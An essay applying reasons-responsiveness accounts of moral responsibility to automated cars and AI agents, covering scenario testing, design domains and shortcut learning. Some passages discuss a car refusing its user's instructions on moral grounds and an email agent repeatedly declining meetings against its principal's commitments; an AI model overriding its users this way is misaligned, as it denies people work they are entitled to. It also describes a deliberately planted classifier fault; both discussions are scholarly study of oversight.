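Alfred Mele built a case in which the difficulty is extreme. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite everything his family has said and offered. He stays home on his daughter's wedding day. If his house had been on fire, he would have gone out and attended the wedding, because raging fires frighten him even more than leaving does. The laws of nature are the same in that scenario, and Fred leaves for a reason, so his reactivity is sufficient for responsibility. Mele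 doubts that Fred is responsible for staying in, because he is not responsible for his phobia and it takes something as frightening as a fire to move him.

Fischer and Ravizza replied by comparing Fred with two people who more clearly lack control, one whose urges are literally irresistible and one whose brain somebody is manipulating to make him behave as Fred does. Fred's urge is strong but resistible, and they mark this difference by calling him responsible and the other two not. They would not blame him for missing the wedding, and they suggest that the drastic incentive he needs could help in working out a theory of blame. In a footnote they also apply the "all of a piece" claim to him, saying that his mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had for going out.

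The footnote assumes what Mele's case puts in doubt. The fire shows that at least one motive can overcome Fred's fear of going out, but not that the thought of his daughter could ever have got him through the door.

A defender of the account could reply that such an extreme reason triggers a different mechanism. If Fred panics at the sight of flames, his escape doesn't show how the mechanism that kept him at home responds to reasons, and the fire scenario fails the requirement that the same kind of mechanism operate. This reply gives Mele the verdict he wants, but the defender must then give up the footnote, which needs the same mechanism in both scenarios. The defender also needs a principled way to tell mechanisms apart, because otherwise they could claim that a new mechanism was operating whenever a reaction was inconvenient for the account.

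In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) concedes that telling mechanisms apart is a puzzle for his strategy. He considers Carl Ginet's proposal to drop mechanisms and ask what the agent *as he actually was* would have done. Fischer finds the proposal attractive but suspects that the puzzle will come back. For instance, we would still have to decide whether a panicking Fred is Fred as he actually was.

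Fischer concedes more about Fred than he and Ravizza did in 2000. He is open to Mele's suggestion to strengthen the reactivity condition so that people with maladies as severe as Fred's no longer meet it. He imagines "spheres of responsiveness", where a reaction in the outer spheres need not indicate enough responsiveness for responsibility. He doesn't say where the border would be and thinks it may be hard to specify. In a footnote he adds that reactivity could still be all of a piece, since an agent who can react to any reason may have great difficulty doing so in a particular context. But if difficulty in the particular context can excuse someone, a general capacity to react no longer settles whether he was responsible.

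McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, makes a criticism he describes as similar to Mele's. He suggests making reactivity strong enough to defeat such charges, and observes that it could still be weaker than receptivity. Mele pointed out to him that it is hard to say how much weaker. McKenna also makes a point close to one of Ishtiyaque Haji's, that one can keep the reason the same and vary the background beliefs. In Fred's case, one would keep the wedding as the reason and suppose, say, that he believed the streets were empty. If he would then go, he can act on this particular reason, which could not be established by showing that he would leave the house because of a fire.

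One can also limit which reasons count. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, argued that an earlier version of the theory set too weak a condition by requiring only one possible reason for doing otherwise, and that constraining the relevant reasons would fix this. Waller (2014), in *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, refines weak reactivity in response to Mele's case by distinguishing weakly sufficient reasons from strongly sufficient ones.

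One way to draw such a line would be by how far a reason outweighs its rivals. The wedding is reason enough to go out, and a burning house is a much stronger reason. Someone who responds to the weaker reason will presumably also respond to a stronger one of the same kind, but the reverse doesn't follow. A test for reactivity should therefore use reasons no stronger than the one the agent ignored.

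### One reaction in a system of many parts

A human-machine system is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible scenario with its configuration unchanged, it registers a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of that reason. The configuration includes the hardware and software, the rules, and the division of work between people and machine.

The definition no longer includes the word "chooses", since a car and its driver do not jointly choose anything, so it depends more on the word "because". To show that the car stopped because a child was in front of it, and not by coincidence, an investigator would have to trace the stop back from the brakes, through a command or a foot on the pedal, to a state that carried the information about the child.

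The philosopher Randolph Clarke, summarising Fischer and Ravizza's account, adds that the actual laws of nature stay fixed across the scenarios. No car travelling at 100 km/h can stop within ten metres on a wet road, so a scenario in which it does is not evidence of its reactivity.

Suppose a car reliably registers people in the road, but its rules cancel every braking command that its planner issues for them. Its driver trusts the automation and never touches the pedals. The car also has a smoke detector in the cabin, wired directly to an emergency stop. If the cabin catches fire, which is a sufficient reason to stop, the detector registers the smoke and the car stops because of it, with its configuration unchanged. The car is therefore weakly reactive. Since it also registers people as reasons to brake, it meets the definition of moderate reasons-responsiveness, even though it never brakes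 for them and will run over anyone in its path.

Fischer and Ravizza can at least claim that Fred leaves a burning house by the same will that kept him inside on other days. Nobody could claim this of the car, because its emergency stop has its own sensor and wire and plays no role when someone is standing in the road.

The inference fails in general. Suppose a system has several routes from registered reasons to action, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the sets of reasons on which the separate routes act. The system as a whole acts on the union of these sets. One reaction proves only that the union is not empty. Reactivity is all of a piece only if the union is empty or contains every registered reason, and the way people build cars does not guarantee that.

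Part of the inference still holds, because all the routes end at the same brakes. One hard stop for smoke is therefore good evidence that the brakes can also stop the car for a pedestrian under similar conditions. An investigator may generalise from one reaction to others as far as they share machinery. In a car the shared machinery may be only the brakes, whereas in a person it might be extensive, and if Fischer and Ravizza are right it includes everything after recognition.

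A single route can also have gaps. The earlier car, whose rule cancels the command to brake for people wheeling bicycles, acts on its reason to brake for everyone else but never on the same reason when there is a bicycle. The "all of a piece" claim rules out such local gaps. Fischer says of people that they could have acted on the reason but would have found it very difficult. That reply can't defend the claim for the car, because the car makes no effort and the rule blocks the command every time.

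The reply about different mechanisms looked makeshift in Fred's case, but it has a firm basis here because an engineer can point to the emergency stop on a wiring diagram. Still, it would be a mistake to hold fixed only the route that actually operated. A driver who brakes after the planner fails to brake is also using a separate route, and he is part of how the system responds to pedestrians. It makes more sense to count every route but treat each reaction as evidence only about reasons that would operate through the same route.

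### How the parts combine

If several routes count, we need to know how often at least one of them stops the car. The figures that follow are hypothetical and only illustrate the arithmetic. Realistic values would have to come from studies of people taking over from automation, and would probably vary with the length of the warning and what the driver was doing when it came.

Consider a set of cases in which someone is standing in the car's path. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the machine does its part, *p* the share of *those* cases in which the car then stops, and *q* the share of the remaining cases in which it stops anyway. The share of all cases in which the car stops is then

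S = a × p + (1 − a) × q.

The same formula covers a driver who backs up the machine and a driver on whom the machine depends.

| Arrangement | a | p | q | Car stops | Failures in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine brakes, driver catches 60% of its misses | 95% | 100% | 60% | 98% | 20 |
| Machine brakes, driver catches 20% of its misses | 95% | 100% | 20% | 96% | 40 |
| Machine alerts, driver must then brake | 95% | 90% | 0% | 85.5% | 145 |

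In the first two arrangements, the calculation uses how often the driver brakes *given that the machine has not*, rather than how often he brakes overall. This rate can change without any change in him. Suppose four encounters in five happen in good light and one in five in bad light. Alone, the driver would brake in 70% of the encounters in good light and 20% of those in bad light, or 60% overall. If the machine is equally likely to miss in good and bad light, he catches 60% of its misses. If all its misses occur in bad light, he catches 20%. The system therefore fails twice as often in the second case, with the same driver and the same 95% machine.

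The average of 96% also obscures where the failures occur. This system never fails in good light. In bad light, the machine brakes in 75% of cases and the driver catches a fifth of the rest, so the whole system succeeds in 80%. Of every 1,000 cases, 200 occur in bad light, and these include all 40 failures.

Improving the machine may not help if the driver adapts to it. If the machine brakes in 90% of cases and the driver catches 60% of its misses, the car stops in 96% of cases. Suppose engineers halve the machine's misses, but the driver watches the road less because there is less to do, and catches only 20% of the remaining misses. The car still stops in 96% of cases, though a manufacturer who tested only the machine would report a large improvement.

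The third arrangement does worse than either of its parts. The machine alerts the driver in 950 cases out of 1,000, and he brakes in 855 of those. If he also notices people without an alert and brakes in 20% of the cases the machine misses, the total rises only from 85.5% to 86.5%. A rule that reserves hard braking for the driver is enough to turn the second arrangement into something like the third, though the people who write it may well think it gives the human more control.

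The 95% and 90% figures can also help an investigator separate the two halves of responsiveness. If every alert reaches the driver in time and he understands it, the first figure measures how often the system registers the reason, and the second measures how often it acts on a reason it has registered. A system with the figures swapped would still stop the car in 85.5% of cases, but it would mainly need better detection and alerts, whereas the original system mainly needs work on whatever keeps the driver from braking. An investigator also needs to divide the driver's failures this way, because a driver who never heard the alert and one who heard it and froze both count as not braking.

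### A stronger condition and what it costs

The examples suggest asking of a system's reactions what Fischer and Ravizza ask only of recognition. Where R(s) = 1 marks a registered reason, as before, write A(s) = 1 when the system also does otherwise because of that reason. Weak reactivity requires A(s) = 1 in a single scenario. The stronger condition looks at all the scenarios in which R(s) = 1, separately for each kind of reason on which the system is supposed to act:

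1. The system acts on registered reasons of that kind reliably, and not just once.
2. A(s) meets the order condition already set for R(s), so a stronger reason moves the system if a weaker one does.
3. A(s) meets the likeness condition too, so irrelevant differences change nothing.

The car that stops only for smoke fails the first condition with respect to people in the road, and the car with the rule about bicycles fails the third. Reliability has to be a separate requirement because a system with some randomness in it might at some point act on almost any reason, and because a car that never braked for anyone would satisfy the other two conditions. These conditions don't set how reliable the system must be.

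A standard this high would be wrong for people, because it would excuse the weak-willed thief. That objection does not apply to a car, which nobody proposes to blame. But the driver is still a person, so the lower standard still applies to him. If he hears the alert, understands it and freezes, the system has failed to react, whether or not he is responsible. Deciding whether he is responsible would require knowing, as with Fred, whether moving his foot was merely difficult or literally impossible.

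Raising the standard for systems creates a problem about responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make human control depend on responsiveness, so the less responsive a car is, the stronger its manufacturer's case would be that no human was in control of it and therefore that no human is to blame.

Fischer and Ravizza answer the human version of this argument. A drunk driver may be unresponsive to reasons by the time he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to the drinking. They say the same about phobias and addictions that people are responsible for having. By the same reasoning, the people who wrote the rule about bicycles, or decided to sell the car with it, are responsible for what the car later fails to do if they were in control when they decided and could have foreseen the result. Some failures will be hard to foresee, such as those caused by a gap between two rules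 written by different teams. In those cases, the stronger condition does leave fewer people to hold responsible.

The stronger condition also takes more work to test. An engineer can establish weak reactivity by observing one stop for any sufficient reason. To establish the stronger condition, she has to test each kind of reason along each route, with the driver in place, and in the conditions where machine and driver are likely to fail together.

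Greater reactivity can also make the road less safe, because the system will act more often on reasons it registers by mistake. Suppose that over the 1,000 encounters in the third arrangement, the planner also ranks braking first on 400 occasions when nobody is there. The driver looks up, sees an empty road and ignores nine in ten of these alerts, which leaves 40 needless hard stops. If the operator now lets the planner brake hard by itself, the car stops for 95 more people but also makes 360 more needless hard stops. On a quiet street, this trade-off is easy to accept. On a motorway, each needless stop may endanger the people in the car behind, and the operator would want a much better classifier before removing the driver's veto.

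## Which counterfactual scenarios belong in the test

A test whose scenarios contain no bicycles will not detect that a car never brakes for people wheeling them, so the choice of scenarios can determine the result. Fischer and Ravizza narrow the choice by requiring each scenario to keep the mechanism fixed and include a sufficient reason to do otherwise. For a shoplifter, these rules exclude scenarios in which someone has hypnotised him or he has no good reason to stop. It is harder to say what the rules exclude for a human-machine system.

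### What stays fixed

Suppose the car hits a man wheeling a bicycle, and the manufacturer then retrains the classifier on thousands of pictures of people with bicycles. In a reconstruction, the retrained car stops every time. This shows that the manufacturer could have repaired the fault, which may matter to a court, but it is not evidence that the car in the crash was responsive, because that car had a different classifier. For the same reason, a reconstruction with a more alert driver, or with a new rule that lets the planner brake hard, is not evidence that the original system was responsive.

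The driver is harder to hold fixed than the software. He was looking at his phone when the car hit the man. If an investigator counts this as part of the mechanism, the driver is on his phone in every scenario and never looks up. If she counts it as a circumstance, she can test scenarios in which the phone is in his pocket, and the system will seem better than it was. A workable compromise is to keep everything as it was until the reason appears, and then let the reason have its effects. In each scenario the driver starts by looking at his phone, and he looks up only if the alert sounds or a passenger shouts. An engineer approving the design for sale has a different question, so she would hold fixed a population of drivers, some of whom use their phones.

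Holding the rules fixed conflicts with the tracking condition, which also covers the reasons of legislators and policy-makers. Suppose a city council decides that cars must give way to people waiting at the kerb. The council's reasons can affect a car only through a change in the car's rules, so if the rules are the same in every scenario, no car can respond to those reasons. In this case the investigator has to hold fixed instead the procedure the operator uses to learn of new laws and turn them into rules.

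Retraining can also belong to such a procedure. A company that reviews every near miss and retrains its classifier within a month has both a slow mechanism, which includes the retraining, and a fast one, which has about two seconds to brake. The retrained classifier may be the best available evidence about the slow mechanism, but it is irrelevant to whether the fast one could have registered the man with the bicycle.

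### The nearest scenario or a range

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven express responsiveness using Nozick's conditionals. The usual way to evaluate such a conditional is to consider the nearest scenario in which the facts differ, meaning the one most like what actually happened. Fischer and Ravizza consider a range of scenarios, which can give the opposite result for the same car.

Suppose a car does not stop at a crossing that commuters use on foot, because the crossing is empty. In the nearest scenario in which it has a reason to stop, a commuter who was in fact running a few seconds late steps out in front of it. The classifier recognises ordinary pedestrians, so the car stops and passes the test on the nearest-scenario reading. The range reading also covers other people who might have been on the crossing, including a man wheeling a bicycle, a woman in a wheelchair, a child crouching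 to pick up a coin and a worker carrying a ladder. The car fails the test on this reading because the classifier misses all four and the car drives into them.

The disagreement can also go in the opposite direction. A second car recognises all these people, but for ten minutes every evening the low sun shines straight into its camera at this crossing. The late commuter would have stepped out during those ten minutes. This car fails on the nearest-scenario reading, although it recognises almost everyone across the range.

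An investigator who wants to know what would have happened on one particular evening needs the nearest scenario. It is a poor basis for judging the car itself, because the result depends on who happened to be running late. If it had been the woman in the wheelchair, the first car would have failed without any difference in its hardware, software or rules. A range is therefore the better choice for a property that is supposed to belong to the mechanism. (Whether a miss in a close scenario should count for more than a miss in a distant one is a question about degrees of responsiveness.)

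A range needs limits, and looking only at what actually happened, as Sartorio does, doesn't avoid the need to draw them. On her account, an agent is sensitive to reasons if the absence of reasons to do otherwise is among the actual causes of the action. A man who shoots his enemy, but would have held back if the enemy had dependent children, acts partly because there are no such children. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* objects that this lets in too many causes. If someone stays at home for the weekend, the absence of interesting films is one cause, but so is the absence of brutal intruders. Someone still has to decide which absences matter, and for the car at the crossing that means deciding which people to imagine there.

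### Changing the facts and changing the reasons

The tracking condition covers both facts and human reasons, so a test needs some scenarios that change only the facts on the street and others that change only the human reasons.

Suppose an operator runs automated cars past a primary school. The cars recognise children in any weather and brake for anyone in their path. After a near miss, the operator decides that they should slow to walking pace near the gate at closing time, because children may run out. But the software accepts speed settings only by type of road, and the school is on a main road. The operator can't slow the cars there without slowing them on every main road in the city, so they still drive past at 50 km/h. The cars therefore fail the test when the operator's reasons change, even though they pass it when the facts on the road change.

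Model B adopts a new priority within a minute of the operator entering it, and slows down whenever it recognises children near the gate. However, its classifier often mistakes children in raincoats for litter bins, so the model passes when the operator's reasons change but fails when children arrive on a rainy day. A single score for "responsiveness" could be the same for both models, although Model B needs a better classifier and the other model needs a better way of entering settings.

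The scenarios must also last long enough for the relevant reason to become apparent. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply the tracking condition to AI agents that carry out long series of small actions. In their example, an agent manages correspondence for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting in a given week, the refusal is defensible because the slot is taken or the topic is marginal. But most of the refusals are to students, whom she is committed to mentoring.

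A tester could replay any one of those refusals with the slot free and find that the agent accepts the meeting. But the agent has missed a reason that bears on the week as a whole, the commitment to the students. To find out whether the agent tracks that commitment, the tester would have to compare whole weeks, some under a principal who cares about mentoring and some under one who doesn't.

### When the people are mistaken

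It is less clear how to change the human reasons in a scenario if people can be wrong about them. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes *motivating* reasons, the beliefs and desires on which someone acts, from *normative* reasons, the facts that count in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. People can also be wrong about which actions the facts count in favour of.

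Suppose a driver presses the accelerator because he believes the road is clear, but a woman is standing in it. The system should accelerate if it is meant to track his motivating reasons, and brake if it is meant to track normative reasons. The tester must decide which kind of reason the system should track before scoring this scenario.

Veluwenkamp notes that earlier attempts to apply the tracking condition focused on intentions and plans, and argues that these are the wrong things to track, because a person acting under hypnosis or from an irresistible craving also has motivating reasons. Such a person can't act on the good reasons for stopping, so theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's must be about normative reasons. This seems right as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, who refer to the reasons there are.

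If a tester changes only the driver's belief about the road, the system's behaviour should stay the same, so such scenarios can serve as controls. Model A was already at fault before the operator changed its policy, because children were running out of the school gate then too.

A system that followed only normative reasons might wrongly refuse its user's instructions. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has excellent reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. It does seem right, though, for a car to refuse to run over a neighbour's flower bed for revenge. A competent adult's wish to go somewhere may itself be a fact that counts in favour of taking him, but the tester then has to decide how much it counts,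 and she can't work that out from the distinction between motivating and normative reasons.

Veluwenkamp raises another problem, about whose reasons these are. Classical utilitarians hold that a moral reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If they are right, he argues, no set of reasons belongs to the operator and not to the designer, so knowing which reasons a system tracks cannot show who is responsible for it. He prefers to leave responsibility to the tracing condition and require only that the system track the relevant reasons and facts, no matter whose they are. Baum and colleagues answer that people acquire reasons through their roles. The head of the research group has reasons to make time for students because she supervises them. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only for systems with someone in such a role.

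Roles help a tester list scenarios. The driver's role covers the seconds before a collision, and the operator's covers where the cars may run. But the woman in the road has no role in running the car, so the test includes her interests only if those roles include duties towards her. Veluwenkamp's solution includes her interests directly, which seems a safer way to make sure that nobody leaves her out.

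### Near and remote reasons

Even one person has several reasons for wanting a car to do something. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (2019), a driver wants the car to steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, because she plans to go home, and because she wants to be rested for work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. Near reasons include the intention to brake or steer right. Remote ones include the plan to get home safely and, further out, a society's norms and laws. Veluwenkamp keeps the scale but points out that motivating and normative reasons occur at both ends of it.

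The difference matters in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's analysis of a fatal 2016 crash, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. If a test changes only the driver's near reasons, the car passes, since it would have slowed if he had pressed the brake in time. If the test includes his plan to reach his destination safely, the car fails. It did not detect the lorry, and it could not tell that the driver was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, provided that it makes the car responsive to such plans.

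Near and remote reasons can conflict, so a tester also needs to know which should prevail. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two illustrative rules. The system should respond to a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more remote one, and it should respond to the nearest of the reasons that remain. They imagine Lucy, who insists on driving herself through fog. Her car lets her, but swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen, because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John then reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and instructs him to help, because the legal duty to rescue is more remote than his plan to go home.

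These rules give a definite expected response in many scenarios, but they equate remoteness with importance. Suppose the operator has a general policy of driving smoothly for its passengers' comfort, and the driver sees a child and intends to brake hard. The driver's intention is less remote than the policy and conflicts with it, so on a literal reading of the rules the car should not brake hard. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other rules could implement other policies, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. The scale is more useful as a checklist, because a tester who works along it is less likely to overlook remote reasons, such as those of legislators.

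### The design domain as a boundary

Makers of automated vehicles already design their systems for a limited set of conditions, such as particular types of road, weather and other road users. This set is called the operational design domain. It is a natural boundary for the scenarios in the test, since a car designed for dry motorways is not expected to cope with snow.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose extending this into a *moral* operational design domain, which covers what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but ought to use it for nails. For a car, the moral reasons in the domain might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. The moral domain can also exclude reasons. Kozlovski suggests that it could exclude whether the passenger has chosen a good destination, in which case the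 car would take the gambler to his casino.

One objection is that a manufacturer who sets the domain's boundary can make any car pass. If the classifier misses people with bicycles, the manufacturer can declare that the car is only for roads without them. In the extreme case, the domain is empty, and the order and likeness conditions hold trivially because no scenario could violate them. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions rule out the empty domain, since a system must register a reason in some scenarios and act on a reason in at least one. But a domain with only a few easy scenarios would meet those requirements.

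Restricting where people use a machine is itself a way of controlling it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people must be able to decide that using an AI system is unacceptable in certain contexts. An operator that keeps its cars off city streets because they fail to detect people with bicycles has recognized a reason and acted on it, even though the classifier has not improved.

This reply is convincing only if something enforces the restriction without relying on the ability the car lacks. A map and a satellite receiver can keep a car on motorways, but nothing in the car can keep it on "roads where nobody is wheeling a bicycle", because it would have to recognise the man with the bicycle to detect that it had left its domain. The test should therefore also include scenarios just outside the boundary, where the expected response is different and may be to refuse to start, call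 the driver or stop somewhere safe.

A narrow domain also excludes fewer scenarios when the test covers the driver as well as the software. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe the car industry's usage, in which the domain applies to the automation and a human driver is responsible outside it. That driver is still part of the human-machine system. When the car leaves the motorway and he takes over, the man with the bicycle is back in the test, and the system now has to pass with a driver who may have done nothing for an hour. A scenario outside the software's domain can therefore be left out of the whole system's test only if the vehicle cannot reach the places where the scenario could occur.

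The moral part of the boundary is harder to enforce, and even to locate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect it to remain blurred, because people disagree about morality and many relevant considerations can't be quantified. They think that whether a system is staying within it has to be deliberated in context and has no simple yes-or-no answer. A tester could at least report the disputed scenarios separately, so readers can see how far the result depends on them.

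### Scenarios with no single right answer

Marking a scenario as a hit or a miss assumes that the reasons in it favour one action. Kozlovski argues that they often don't. The philosopher Joseph Raz describes someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. It may be that neither is better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and usually it wouldn't. Kozlovski calls such cases *reasons underdetermination*. Similarly, an officer facing soldiers who have mutinied over unpaid wages and bad conditions could reasonably negotiate or punish, and no calculation would reveal a best response.

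Kozlovski finds no solution in the proposals discussed above. Normative reasons may themselves leave the choice open, whether inside or outside a moral design domain. The scale of near and remote reasons could settle every choice if it gave each reason a numerical value, but that would require a common unit, which may not exist. This last criticism is a little unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who say that only the relative positions of reasons matter, since a ranking needs no unit. But ranking reasons by closeness to the action does not show which is weightier, so the choice may still be open.

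The definition of a sufficient reason therefore needs to be tighter, because a reason can be strong enough to *justify* doing otherwise without making it wrong to carry on. Suppose the car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. It could wait, which delays the traffic behind, or overtake with plenty of room, which may make the cyclist nervous. If both are reasonable, a car that waits has not missed the reason to overtake. A tester should count a miss only when the reasons require something other than what the car did. When more than one action is acceptable, the tester should check only that the car takes one of them.

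A scoring scheme that ignores this can rank cars in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 100 invented scenarios, 60 with one right answer and 40 open, and its designers have written down a preferred answer for each.

| | Right answer in the 60 clear scenarios | Preferred answer in the 40 open ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Second car | 51 | 38 | 89 |

The second car gets the higher total. But if both cars always do something acceptable in the open scenarios, the second makes nine real mistakes to the first car's three.

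The test should keep the open scenarios, because a series of acceptable choices can form an unacceptable pattern. If a car waits behind cyclists in rich neighbourhoods and overtakes them in poor ones, each choice may be reasonable, but the neighbourhood's wealth is irrelevant to whether the car should overtake. So in open scenarios, the likeness condition should allow random variation but rule out variation that follows an irrelevant feature.

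An open scenario may also stop being open. Kozlovski describes two ways to decide when reasons run out. One is to make the standard of comparison more precise. The other comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks a person can create a new reason for an option by committing to it. If an operator has committed to always waiting behind cyclists on narrow roads, a car that overtakes one has arguably missed a reason. The tester should record such commitments before the test, since an operator could otherwise commit afterwards to whatever its cars had done.

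### One mechanism over time

The test could also use actual scenarios instead of possible ones. Vincent (2013), in *Blame, desert and compatibilist capacity*, proposes this as a replacement for Fischer and Ravizza's account of moderate responsiveness. Fischer and Ravizza consider how a mechanism would behave at one time in other possible worlds, whereas Vincent considers whether it responds to reasons sufficiently often over a period of time in the actual world. Vincent's proposal is about people, and is made because, in Vincent's view, Fischer and Ravizza's account cannot justify blame or retributive punishment.

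For a car, this would avoid arguments about which scenario is nearest and where the range ends. Cars have an advantage over people here, because a thousand cars with the same software can meet more pedestrians in a week than one car meets in years, although their drivers will differ. But some reasons come up on the street much less often than others. A fleet may never meet a person in a wheelchair after dark, and its record would then contain no evidence about that case. Every miss in the record also means that a car failed to stop for a real person.

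Software updates cause a further difficulty, because the record has to cover a single mechanism. Suppose a car's first software version stops for 60 of the 100 people with bicycles it meets, and the next version stops for 95 of 100. The combined rate is 77.5 per cent, which is wrong for both versions. A harmful update is more worrying. If the old version stopped for 950 of 1,000 people and the new one has stopped for 5 of 10, the combined rate is still about 94.6 per cent.

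The manufacturer could start a new record with each update, but with monthly updates the record may never become long enough to be useful. It could also carry over the results for components that the update did not change. That is reasonable for a classifier that receives the same images as before, but less so for a driver, who may behave differently once the alert sounds different.

Vincent's approach suits the slow mechanism better, the one that includes the company and its updates. We can count how often, over several years, the company learned that its cars were failing to detect some group of people and fixed the problem. Baum and colleagues recommend a similar cycle for AI agents, in which people set the terms on which an agent acts, let it run, inspect the results and revise the terms. A company with a good record of such changes is responsive to reasons that leave it months to act.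 But a man wheeling a bicycle into the road at night leaves the car about two seconds, and whether it stops for him depends on the software version it is running at that moment.

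## Responding to the facts that give reasons or to features that go with them

Even a large set of scenarios can fail to show what a system responds to if some other feature is present whenever the reason is. Suppose everyone who steps in front of the car during testing is walking. The car may stop because there is a person in the road, or because its classifier detects the outline of two striding legs. That outline is a proxy feature, which usually accompanies the fact that gives the reason but is distinct from it. Testers can't distinguish the two explanations until they include someone whose legs are hidden, such as a man wheeling a bicycle that blocks the car's view of them.

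### Wolves, huskies and snow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the problem with a classifier that learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. In their account it sorts new pictures without fail, but only by looking for snow, which lay behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would therefore call a husky in the snow a wolf. They give three conditions for following the right property:

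1. When presented with a wolf, the system classifies it as a wolf.
2. If it were presented with something other than a wolf, in a great variety of possible worlds, it would not classify it as a wolf.
3. If it were presented with a wolf, in a great variety of possible worlds, it would classify it as a wolf.

The second and third conditions are Nozick's conditionals applied to a range of scenarios. The classifier fails the second when shown a husky in snow and the third when shown a wolf on grass. But a thousand varied scenes could still show every wolf in snow and every husky on grass, and the classifier would pass them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention both snow and green vegetation, so they presumably want the background to vary independently of the animal. The conditions would be clearer if they required this.

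The classifier was real, and Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) made it bad on purpose in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the snow would both have labelled all 20 correctly, so the labels did not favour either rule. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

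To find out whether people would notice, they showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with explanations from a technique called LIME, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer, and answered the same questions again.

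| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, and no comparison group simply looked at the photographs twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. In the first column, more than half of a trained group did not mention the snow, although they had been shown both telltale mistakes.

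Since the experimenters planted the fault, the study can't show how often classifiers acquire one unaided. The same paper has a better example of a fault that wasn't planted. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using a standard collection of newsgroup messages whose headers and authors' names gave away the answer. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages from the same collection, but 57.3% on web pages about the two subjects (819 for each), where guessing would have scored about 50%. A second version, trained after they removed many of these giveaways by hand, did worse on the messages (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%).

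This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Nobody had planted the names and headers. The worse classifier also scored higher on the usual check, a test on held-out data from the same source.

### The tanks and the missile

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give two military examples, neither well supported as history. In the first, machine learning "allegedly" confused enemy and friendly tanks because many enemy tanks in the training pictures stood under clouds and many friendly ones under clear skies. They cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, but his version is about camouflaged tanks and empty forest, and he warned that it "might or might not be fact".

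The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story that go back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and the feature that distinguished the photographs with tanks. In the version Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the photographs with tanks were sunny and those of empty woods were cloudy, while Yudkowsky's version reverses the weather. As Jeff Kaufman points out in *Detecting Tanks*, the Dreyfus paper calls the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without saying so.

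Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did real research on finding tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and Kanal later recalled that it went well enough for the US Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered attending a talk on such a system around that time and suggesting that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. The essay proposes that people retold his suggestion until it was taken for a finding. That is plausible, but Fredkin was writing half a century later, and nobody has established that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system. If it was, he was probably wrong, because their method filtered out overall brightness. The classified files may record an unreported failure, but there is no evidence of one.

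The wolf study is already becoming the same kind of story. The essay quotes a 2017 article that presents the snow classifier as an accident, and the 2018 paper also leaves out that the classifier's makers had planted the fault.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's second, more specific example is Goalkeeper, an automatic gun system for ships. They write that it misclassified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly during the Falklands War because the missile was French, although Argentina had fired it. They don't name the ship, but the story is about HMS Sheffield, which an Exocet struck on 4 May 1982. Goalkeeper can't have been responsible, because the navy first ordered the system in May 1984, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, and in Hansard (1987) a minister still expected it to "enter service shortly".

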